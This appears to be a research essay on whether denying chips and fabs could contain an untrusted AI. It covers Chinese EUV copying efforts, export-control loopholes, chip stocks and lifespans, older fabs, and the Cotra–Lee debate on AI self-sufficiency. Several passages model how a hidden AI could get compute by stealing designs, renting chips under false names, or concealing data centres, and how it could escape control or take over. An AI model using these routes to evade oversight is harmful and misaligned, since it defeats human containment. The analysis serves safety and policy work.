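The Chinese EUV programme is much further from producing anything. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises a December 2025 Reuters report that a team had finished a prototype early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had made no working chips. Former ASML engineers, some of whom had received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars, worked on it under aliases. They used parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

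China's prototype took about four years counting from 2021, when the serious work began, or ten counting from the 2015 plan. ASML's first demonstration machines appeared in 2006, nine years after an American consortium started commercial EUV development. So China may have halved the time or saved none of it, depending on the starting date. Unlike China's prototype, ASML's demonstration machines didn't contain parts from another company's finished product.

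The main weakness is the optics. According to the Reuters account, the team has struggled to make mirrors as precise as Zeiss's, even though it had ASML machines to take apart. The light sources are also weak. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts, against roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources, according to Tom's Hardware's overview. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a source that it said was made with 90% domestic parts. Its power was 15 watts, a fortieth of ASML's (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company promised a commercial version in three to five years.

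Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China's announcements of EUV progress were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Ahn recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but had yet to hear of it being used in mass production.

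UBS also expects no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. Its analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers and placed China where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production. The same gap from 2026 would put Chinese mass production in 2041. Patents seem an unreliable guide to a programme whose engineers use false names, since they may well leave their best work unpatented. But the estimate is reasonably close to the one based on ASML's history, which uses different evidence.

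The Chinese target of 2028 or 2030 is for working chips, so it is consistent with all of this. ASML's experience suggests that the long wait comes after the first working chips are made.

### The machines China could still buy

The DUV programme is weaker evidence than the EUV programme about how long it takes to copy withheld machines, because ASML never stopped selling immersion machines to China. Dutch controls block the best models, but a Chinese fab can still get an older one, the NXT:1980Di, under licence. With multiple patterning, that model can make 7-nanometre chips.

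*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains how Chinese fabs could buy advanced chipmaking machines despite export controls. The American rules depend on which generation of chip a buyer says it will make and whether the buyer is on a list of restricted companies. A fab that is not on the list and says it makes 28-nanometre chips can therefore buy a machine that can make much more advanced ones. The Netherlands also took until September 2024 to extend its controls, nearly two years after the Americans, which gave Chinese fabs time to stock up. The report estimates that Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or about 90 machines.

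These sales probably both slowed and helped the copying. Fabs had little reason to buy from SMEE while they could buy from ASML, but engineers had plenty of good scanners to take apart and study.

The report also recommends that allied governments forbid ASML's engineers from servicing immersion machines in China. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which the engineers often do on site. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs have already been keeping older ASML machines running with outside engineers and grey-market parts. A ban would therefore probably wear the fleet down gradually rather than stop it.

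The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would address both gaps. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the original bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match US limits on sales and servicing. If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would have to extend its own controls to that ally's equipment.

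The Act was not law in early December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that on 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the Act, and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. He described only the export rules, and it would be a large omission if the bill no longer banned servicing. The same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. The Dutch trade minister was on the way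 to Washington to argue against it.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales will only make Chinese rivals build their own machines sooner. He has about €9 billion of yearly revenue to protect, but his argument is fair for DUV, because the threat of a cut-off has already brought Aishengna more orders. It doesn't hold for EUV, because ASML has never sold China an EUV machine and China already has as much incentive as it could have to build its own.

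### Which delays could an AI shorten?

An untrusted AI would start with less than China had. China's EUV programme has more than 3,000 researchers, laboratories, and ASML veterans to guide the work. About 100 recent graduates work solely on taking components apart and figuring out how to make them. An AI might think faster, but how much time that would save depends on how much of the delay comes from thinking.

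An AI could clearly help with some of the work of copying these machines. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project thinks that coding agents could already have helped with it in mid-2026. Simulation can also rule out bad designs before anybody builds them. An AI that was good at hacking might steal drawings, as Chinese hackers have tried to do at ASML several times. Knowledge that ASML's engineers have never written down would be harder to get. People inside the Chinese project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. An AI could try to hire such people. Otherwise it would have to rediscover what they know, partly by reasoning and partly by trial and error.

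Other delays come from physical work and testing. Someone has to polish, coat and measure each mirror, and repeat the work if the measurement is bad. A wafer can take up to six months to pass through a fab, which would allow only about twenty attempts to improve the process in ten years if each had to wait for finished chips from the last. Engineers learn faster than that by running many wafers in parallel and testing single layers, and a clever AI would choose its tests better than they do. But some faults appear only after about a year of use. Running twenty machines at once would reveal common faults sooner, but would help much less with detecting slow wear.

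A rough formula shows how the two kinds of delay combine. If a fraction f of the original time T went on thinking, and an AI thinks s times faster, the new time is

T × ((1 − f) + f / s)

ASML and its customers took 14 years to get from the first EUV demonstration machine in 2006 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. With an AI that thinks ten times faster, that becomes:

- 11.5 years if 20% of the time was thinking
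- 7.7 years if half of it was
- 3.9 years if 80% was

Nobody has measured f, but in the middle case an infinitely fast thinker would still need seven years, so thinking more than ten times faster hardly helps. Fewer or faster experiments would help, but the formula holds their number and speed fixed. The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve both through better simulation and automated laboratories, and calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty.

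China's experience suggests that f was not close to 100%. Its engineers began with much of what ASML had worked out, because they had decades of published research, colleagues who had worked on the real machines, and ASML machines they could open up. They still lacked good enough mirrors and a strong enough light source. Some of what they were missing was surely knowledge, so this doesn't prove that an AI would be equally stuck, but it makes it hard to believe that an AI could go from stolen drawings to a production machine in a few months.

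An AI could try a different design instead of copying ASML's. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator, and an American company, xLight, is developing another accelerator-based source. An AI that thinks fast might find an approach that people have missed. But these two projects are at an early stage and replace only the light source. The Tsinghua design would also need a ring 100 to 150 metres around, which would be hard to build in secret.

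The main weakness of using the late 2030s as the date when denial stops working is that an AI might not need commercial-scale production. ASML moved from demonstration machines to a full prototype in two to four years. If the Chinese programme kept that pace from 2025, it would have an equivalent prototype between 2027 and 2029, though a profitable machine would take another decade. By the earlier estimate, one modern EUV scanner working half the time could print 1.4 million good processors a year. A prototype that managed 1% of this would print 14,000. That is too few to sustain a chipmaker but might be enough for an AI, since it could run several hundred copies of a large model at a few dozen chips each.

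The people trying to copy ASML's machines will also be using AI, whatever an untrusted AI does. If AI shortens their work from fifteen years to eight, a second supplier of EUV machines will exist in the mid 2030s. That supplier will be in a country that has spent years under export controls and may see no reason to help enforce them.

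## How far could an AI get with existing chips and older factories?

An AI that could neither buy nor copy the best chipmaking machines could still try to get compute from existing chips and from the many fabs that have never used EUV.

### The stock in late 2026

Extrapolating from sales, the world was probably running about 42 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by December 2026, up from 16 million a year earlier. Epoch AI put total sales at 20 million by the end of 2025, about two thirds of them made that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Another year at that rate would add 33 million, bringing total sales to 53 million. About 11 million of those would have been sold in the last quarter and not yet installed.

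Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The database covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers, so it leaves out gaming cards. Most of its estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Errors of that size would matter to anyone trying to collect the chips. Smugglers probably took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which was 3% of what designers had sold by then, so a 5% error in the total could hide all of them. A government could get better numbers by demanding the designers' sales records, but those list only the first buyer, and chips can be resold.

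Buyers can also stock up before controls arrive. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of them used processors from TSMC wafers that had entered China before American sanctions took effect.

Most of the stock is in two countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If that still holds, those two governments could reach about 34 million of the 42 million H100-equivalents and would need other countries' help with the remaining 8 million.

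### How long the chips last

Published claims about the life of an AI chip range from one year to ten. The lowest estimate, one to three years for heavily used chips, is from an unnamed AI architect at Google quoted in BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate that AI chips physically last five to ten years, though companies may want to replace them after three to five. It also reports a claim by David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, that about 9% of GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells) fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors.

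Some old chips are still in heavy use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were running at full utilisation, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). The blogger Goedecke collects similar evidence. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old chips at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. An anonymous commenter reported that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year.

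These companies have a reason to make chips sound durable, because longer-lasting chips look like a better investment. A server can also stay in service for years while technicians replace the chips inside it. Still, so many six-year-old chips probably wouldn't be working if heavy use wore them out in one to three years.

Bader's 9% fits Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure may be lower.

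If 9% of chips fail each year, 62% survive five years and 39% survive ten. If all production had stopped in December 2026, the world would have about 16 million H100-equivalents in December 2036, as many as it had at the end of 2025. This assumes that old chips fail no faster than young ones, and few operators have run chips long enough to check.

### Could an AI live on scavenged chips?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks leftover chips could be enough for an AI to rebuild everything else. In a discussion of his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1*, he imagined that all humans die at once and one AI survives. It is about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and it runs on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and another panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap.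 Byrnes expects the chips to last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust, which would give it plenty of time to work out how to make new ones.

A critic replied that the equipment would stop working within weeks or months without the economy that maintains it, mainly because the electricity grid would fail within days. The critic thought the AI would have so little compute and such poor access to raw materials that recovery would take at least 300 to 3,000 years. But when Byrnes pointed out that his AI ran on its own solar panels, not the grid, the critic accepted that it could rebuild supply chains, with great difficulty.

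Byrnes is right that the chips would last for years, although his claim of "decades" goes beyond what anyone has observed. His estimate of hundreds of millions of GPUs in large data centres is too high, since Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

Solar power would work, but each H100 would need about 16 panels and a 15-kilowatt-hour battery to get through a 14-hour night. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 67 watts over days, nights and bad weather.

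The number of solar panels and batteries needed also depends on how many chips one copy of the AI uses. Byrnes assumes that an AI as capable as a human needs at most one, but running one copy of a leading model took a few dozen in 2024. At 30 chips, a copy would need about 500 panels and the batteries of eight electric cars. That is a lot of work for two robots, but a suburb with solar roofs would have the parts.

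The robots are the weakest part of Byrnes's case. His examples are cheap student-built machines that can vacuum and cook under remote control, and replacing a worn motor in another robot is much harder than vacuuming. Researchers could test how long robots can keep each other running by leaving some in a building full of scrap, with an AI to direct them and no human help. But an experiment of that size couldn't show how long it takes to rebuild an industry. Both the critic's estimate of 300 to 3,000 years and Byrnes's confidence that the AI would succeed are guesses.

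The thought experiment also assumes that no people are left to contain the AI. Otherwise, people would soon notice robots stripping solar panels from roofs. An AI in hiding would do better to rent chips under a false name or steal time on someone else's.

### What a 28-nanometre fab could make

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015, shows what an older factory can make. It is a 28-nanometre chip, so making it requires no EUV and hardly any multiple patterning. The table compares the specifications Google's engineers published in 2017 with those of two Nvidia chips.

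| | First TPU | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 1,980 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| Rated power | 75 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Operations per joule | 1.2 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 34 GB | 3,350 GB | 8,000 GB |

The B200 is 49 times as fast as the TPU but does only about four times as much computation per joule. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200 does about three times as much computation per joule as the A100, so on paper the TPU is not far behind Nvidia's best chip of 2020 in efficiency. The TPU achieves this by doing very little besides 8-bit arithmetic for already trained models, and Google did not design it for training.

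To match the arithmetic of 10,000 B200s, an AI would need

10,000 × 4,500 / 92 ≈ 490,000 TPUs

and to match their memory bandwidth it would need

10,000 × 8,000 / 34 ≈ 2.35 million TPUs.

The TPU's die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, is at most 331 square millimetres. About 177 of these fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If 70% of them work, each wafer yields 124 good chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives these totals:

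| | Chips | Wafers | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s | 10,000 | – | 20 MW |
| TPUs, to match arithmetic | 490,000 | 4,000 | 73 MW |
| TPUs, to match memory bandwidth | 2.35 million | 19,000 | 353 MW |

The wafers would be easy to find. A large fab processes tens of thousands a month, so 4,000 over a year would be around 1% of its output. Power would be a bigger problem, because 353 megawatts is the output of a medium-sized power station.

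Memory becomes the limit first because, for each word a language model handles, the processor does only one multiplication and one addition with every weight it fetches from memory. The TPU can do 2,700 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit weight, so its arithmetic units stay busy only if it uses each weight for about 1,350 words at once, for example by working on 1,350 separate conversations. A B200 needs to handle only about 280 words at once.

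An AI with thousands of copies working on different problems could group its work like this, but it would have more trouble making a single copy think quickly. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for every word would fill 13 TPUs, which have 8 gigabytes of memory each. Each TPU would need almost a quarter of a second to read its share of the weights, so the model could produce about four words a second, compared with about 80 on one B200.

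Spreading the model over more chips would speed it up, but the chips would need fast connections to each other, which the first TPU lacks. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and connections as well as on operations per second. By that measure, according to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone therefore probably overstates what old chips can do.

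Using graphics memory could fix much of the bandwidth problem. Google used cheap, slow memory, and its engineers calculated that the graphics memory of the time would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold. With that increase, about 470,000 chips would match the B200s on bandwidth, roughly the number needed to match them on arithmetic. The AI would have to obtain graphics memory, but it is far more common than high-bandwidth memory, since every gaming card contains some.

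Fabs without EUV can already do much better than 28 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. It still expects China's existing machines to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. That would be more than enough to keep a million chips running, though it is a poor result for a company competing with Nvidia. If 9% of the chips fail each year, 90,000 replacements are needed, and Huawei's target would supply 800,000 even if each accelerator takes two dies.

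Including older fabs would make compute denial a much larger job. Inspectors would have to watch every fab that can make 28-nanometre chips, and would also need a way to recognise AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips that score at least 4,000 when their speed in trillions of operations per second is multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. The first TPU scores 736, so a rule with that threshold would not cover it, however many an AI collected.

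### Software that needs fewer chips

Better software reduces the number of chips an AI needs for a given level of ability. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one to teach it much of what the large one can do. They can divide a model into parts and use only a few of them for each word. They can also store the weights less precisely, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that by 2025 this method could bring little further improvement.

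Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year. This overstates the effect of software because it also includes cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to remove both and estimated that software alone made models about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 30 chips today would need ten after one year, three or four after two years and about one after three years. Byrnes's assumption of one chip per copy then looks much less extreme, at least for an AI no more capable than today's.

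Compared with this, chip failures hardly matter. If 9% of an AI's chips fail each year, its software has to improve by only 10% a year to make up for the loss.

A cut-off AI would probably not keep up the threefold rate by itself, because finding better methods takes experiments, which use compute. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies use many times as much compute for experiments and failed attempts as for the final training of a model. But an AI that could read other people's research, or download their models, would benefit from experiments it had not run.

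Some dangerous abilities already need very little compute. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to use a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second one. Even if the whole sum paid for the first data centre, $1,000 would buy about 175 hours on one H100, or 22 hours on a server with eight. It would actually buy more, because part of the sum pays for the second. No plausible control on chip factories would stop an AI from getting the use of eight chips.

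### What a cut-off AI would keep, and what it would lose

With a fixed stock of chips, an AI could keep running and make copies of itself until it had used all their capacity. Training a successor would be much harder. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 operations, which would take an H100 about 4,000 years at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. The next table divides those 4,000 years among larger numbers of chips and assumes that each running copy needs 30 chips.

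| H100-equivalents | Copies it could run | Time for one large training run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 134 years | 33 kW |
| 1,000 | 33 | 4 years | 1.1 MW |
| 10,000 | 333 | 5 months | 11 MW |
| 660,000 | 22,000 | 2 days | 730 MW |

The last row is the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. The training times are optimistic, because they assume that the chips are in one place with fast connections and that the first attempt works. At the companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, the final training run used less than a quarter of the compute spent on research and development. With that overhead, 10,000 chips would take more than a year and a half.

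Scattering the chips would make them harder to find and much less useful for training. Thirty chips in each of a thousand buildings could run a thousand copies of the AI, but training needs thousands of chips to exchange results continually, which is slow over ordinary internet connections. Ostrovsky expects companies to train models across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable, but a hidden AI would struggle to order that cable without raising suspicion.

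A site with 10,000 chips might be easier to hide than it sounds. The largest AI data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. In late 2026, a 10,000-chip site would look like an ordinary commercial data centre.

A cut-off AI's compute would certainly stop growing. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If other developers kept that up for three years, their training runs would be 64 to 125 times larger, while the AI's stock of chips would have shrunk by a quarter. Better software would not close the gap if the other developers had it too. The AI would face more capable rivals each year, and the people containing it could use them to look for it.

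A moratorium that stopped all chip production would take away that advantage. The other developers would be limited to the chips they already had, and an AI with 10,000 hidden chips would have years to finish a training run.

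## How much of chipmaking still depends on people?

An untrusted AI that wanted more chips than it could steal or hide would do best to get the output of a working fab. At present, it would need thousands of people to cooperate, or at least not to know what they were helping with. Those people can refuse an order, ask awkward questions or walk out, and a fab that ran without staff would remove that check.

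### What runs without people, and what doesn't

Wafers in a modern fab travel in sealed containers that hold up to 25 each. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the containers between machines and lower them onto a loading port, where a robot arm takes the wafers out, so technicians rarely touch a wafer. In some older fabs with less of this equipment, people still carry the containers, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026). The older fabs that could make simple AI processors may therefore need more staff per wafer than the newest ones.

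Software does the scheduling. A wafer goes back to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and thousands of wafers share those machines, so a program called a manufacturing execution system tracks every container of wafers and decides where it goes next. Other programs control the process by comparing measurements of the wafers with target values and correcting the machine settings, for example by shortening the next deposition if the last film came out too thick.

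People do most of the physical work that keeps the machines running. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper, lists machine maintenance, the supply of parts and the upkeep of the building's systems among these jobs. Machines that etch wafers or deposit films gradually become dirty and corroded inside, so technicians have to open them, clean them, replace worn parts and run test wafers before production resumes. Engineers also track down faults, which can be slow because an inspection may reveal a defect many steps after the one that caused it.

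Industry insiders put automation at Samsung's fabs at 90% for making the circuits and 80% for packaging, according to Eastmoney's *三星电子拟引入机器人“造芯” 已成立专门团队 预计年内敲定合作方* (2026). It is unclear what these percentages measure, and they don't show how long a fab could run without people. If people did only 10% of the work but that 10% included every repair, the fab would still eventually stop without them.

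| Job | Who or what mostly does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving wafers between machines | Overhead vehicles, or people in some older fabs |
| Choosing each wafer's next machine | Software |
| Correcting machine settings | Software, within limits that engineers set |
| Checking pumps and gas equipment | People, with walking robots at a few plants |
| Cleaning machines and replacing parts | People |
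| Tracing unfamiliar faults | Engineers, with some help from AI |
| Installing machines and building fabs | People |

The last row matters most for an AI trying to grow. People have to pour the foundations of a new fab, fit miles of pipe and duct, and assemble and align each machine on site. Outside the fab, chipmaking also depends on miners, chemical workers, lorry drivers, power station crews, and the staff of the toolmakers and their suppliers. An AI that took over a fully unmanned fab would not need the fab's own workers, but it would still depend on all these other people.

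### The robots of 2026

Samsung has set up a group to develop robots for its chip factories. The group will probably start with preventive maintenance, servicing machines on a schedule before they fail (Wang 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in 2028. Eastmoney mentions wheeled vehicles and robot arms that would take over repetitive jobs. In March 2026 Samsung also announced that it would automate all its factories with AI and robots by 2030.

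Preventive maintenance is a sensible place to start automating, because the same job recurs on many identical machines. A robot that replaces one kind of part can practise thousands of times, but this experience would help much less with a fault that nobody has seen before.

Samsung has asked its suppliers, including the world's five largest toolmakers, to build in AI that spots errors and defects before they stop a machine, according to 권's *삼성전자, 반도체 협력사에 “AI로 장비 고장·오류 사전 대응” 주문...장비업계 기술 전략 바뀌나* (2026). Samsung also has a platform for sharing process data with toolmakers and parts suppliers in real time. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) describes the platform as groundwork for an unmanned fab, and its headline presents the project as a way to stop union strikes from choking production. If that is part of the motive, chipmakers would pay to remove workers' ability to stop a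 fab.

*Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three memory makers are working on common charging standards for mobile robots. The talks cover batteries, connectors, charging stations and the communication between them, and common standards would let a fab mix robots from different manufacturers. "Alliance" overstates this, since EconoTimes describes discussions between working-level staff, with no approved specification or schedule. A shared charger would make fab robots cheaper to adopt, but it wouldn't let them do any new jobs.

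GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes older types of chip, has the robots with the longest record. It has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont plant for more than four years. In Singapore, two Spots have covered nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). That is roughly two kilometres and 200 inspections a day for each robot.

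The Spot robots in Singapore patrol the sub-fab, the floor beneath the production area that holds supporting equipment. They read gauges and take the temperature of pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, as 최 (2026) describes in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*. Subhani (2026), in *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*, adds that they report likely problems and suggest solutions. Spot can find an overheating pump, but a technician still has to fix it. GlobalFoundries wants to more than double the number of inspections and is sending Spot robots to its plants in New York State and Dresden.

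GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027, in what the companies call the first trial of its kind in chipmaking. Atlas is supposed to take on work that needs arms, but the companies have not named the tasks, according to Kommersant's *Человекоподобных роботов Atlas впервые испытают на заводах по выпуску чипов* (2026). Engineers will look for suitable jobs, work out how the plant would have to change, and then start training the robot. Atlas will have to move and work reliably among dense pipes and machinery without breaking cleanliness rules. Nobody will know how well it can do this until some time in 2027.

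### If every human died

Ajeya Cotra calls the end point of this process a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Even if AI knew how to run every power station, it might not be able to build robots fast enough to keep the grid up if people were still running the stations when they died.

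The AIs would have to keep repairing and replacing their power supply, buildings and eventually chips just to stay switched on. They could make more copies for a while by improving their software, but after that they would need new chips and power stations, and the whole supply chain behind them. To grow much further, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short. They might also need to protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

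Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also be killing itself. An AI needs much less than this to be dangerous. She thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that this was more likely than not within ten years and might happen within five. She expects AI to be running its whole supply chain at most a couple of years after it becomes able to. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology, and that AI companies could take over any part of the chain that lagged behind.

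Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks this is far too soon. In his debate with Cotra, he gave the milestone a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't point to any technical breakthrough they still needed.

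Cotra expects self-sufficiency earlier than Lee does, partly because she allows that very intelligent AI might skip factory robots and develop tiny self-copying machines instead. That possibility would give her some reason for an earlier forecast even if Lee were right about everything that follows.

### Hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects that their AI limits them more than their hardware does, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more capable.

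Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's related argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, which leaves an AI with little to learn from.

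Collier also raised the counterargument that robots don't have to feel things the way people do. Self-driving cars add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with mass production; if not, the hand would first require a new invention.

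Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This seems especially important for fabs, because chipmakers have already redesigned their plants around machines once, when they put wafers into standard containers that an overhead vehicle can grip. Samsung now asks toolmakers for AI, and it could also ask them for parts that a crude gripper can remove. A fab also has flat floors, good lighting and a fixed set of machines, so it is an easier place for a clumsy robot than a house or a mine.

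But redesign takes time and works only for new equipment, and lithography machines can last for decades. An AI that took over today's fabs would have to maintain machines designed for human hands.

### Robots that wear out

Lee worries about robots' durability at least as much as their dexterity. A human body can work for decades with the right inputs, but a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however clever it is.

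Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robots were as good as human bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production gets going, but he had doubts about repairs, a problem that increasing production doesn't solve. Even after a fully capable prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

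How much durability matters depends on how many robots the AI needs. Lee remarked that if a thousand were enough, an AI could put up with robots that broke down every week and just keep repairing or replacing them. If each worn-out robot needs replacing, the numbers look like this:

| Robots at work | Replacements a year if each lasts a week | If each lasts a year | If each lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
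| 1,000 | 52,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 52 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 520 million | 10 million | 1 million |

Bank of America expected companies to sell 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from 20,000 in 2025, according to Subhani. At that rate, the industry could just about keep a thousand robots working if each lasted a week. It would have to grow more than a hundredfold to keep ten million working if each lasted a year, and the bank expects sales to reach 10 million a year by 2035. Repairing robots would reduce the number of new ones needed, but people or other robots would have to do the repairs.

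Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Growth from 20,000 to 90,000 in a year is some evidence of a takeoff, but buyers may be testing most of these robots rather than getting useful work out of them, and Subhani describes the humanoids on sale as limited in what they can do. GlobalFoundries' technology chief thinks fully functional ones are not far away, but the company hopes to sell the chips that go into them. Figures for repair costs and working life would be better evidence than sales, and Lee listed cost and repairability among the things he would watch.

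### What the engineers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the engineers' tacit knowledge while the engineers are still around, so it may no longer be tacit by the time it matters. She added that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover much of what was lost by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

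Lee questioned whether TSMC has much incentive to automate its fabs. Automation would save the salaries of thousands of workers, but he wasn't sure it would make the fabs run any faster. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there mainly to step in when something breaks. Collier replied that the United States struggles to find trained staff for new fabs, and Cotra added that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips. If a shortage of experts limits expansion, an AI with their knowledge would be worth far more than their salaries. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the bottleneck was the difficulty of passing on that knowledge.

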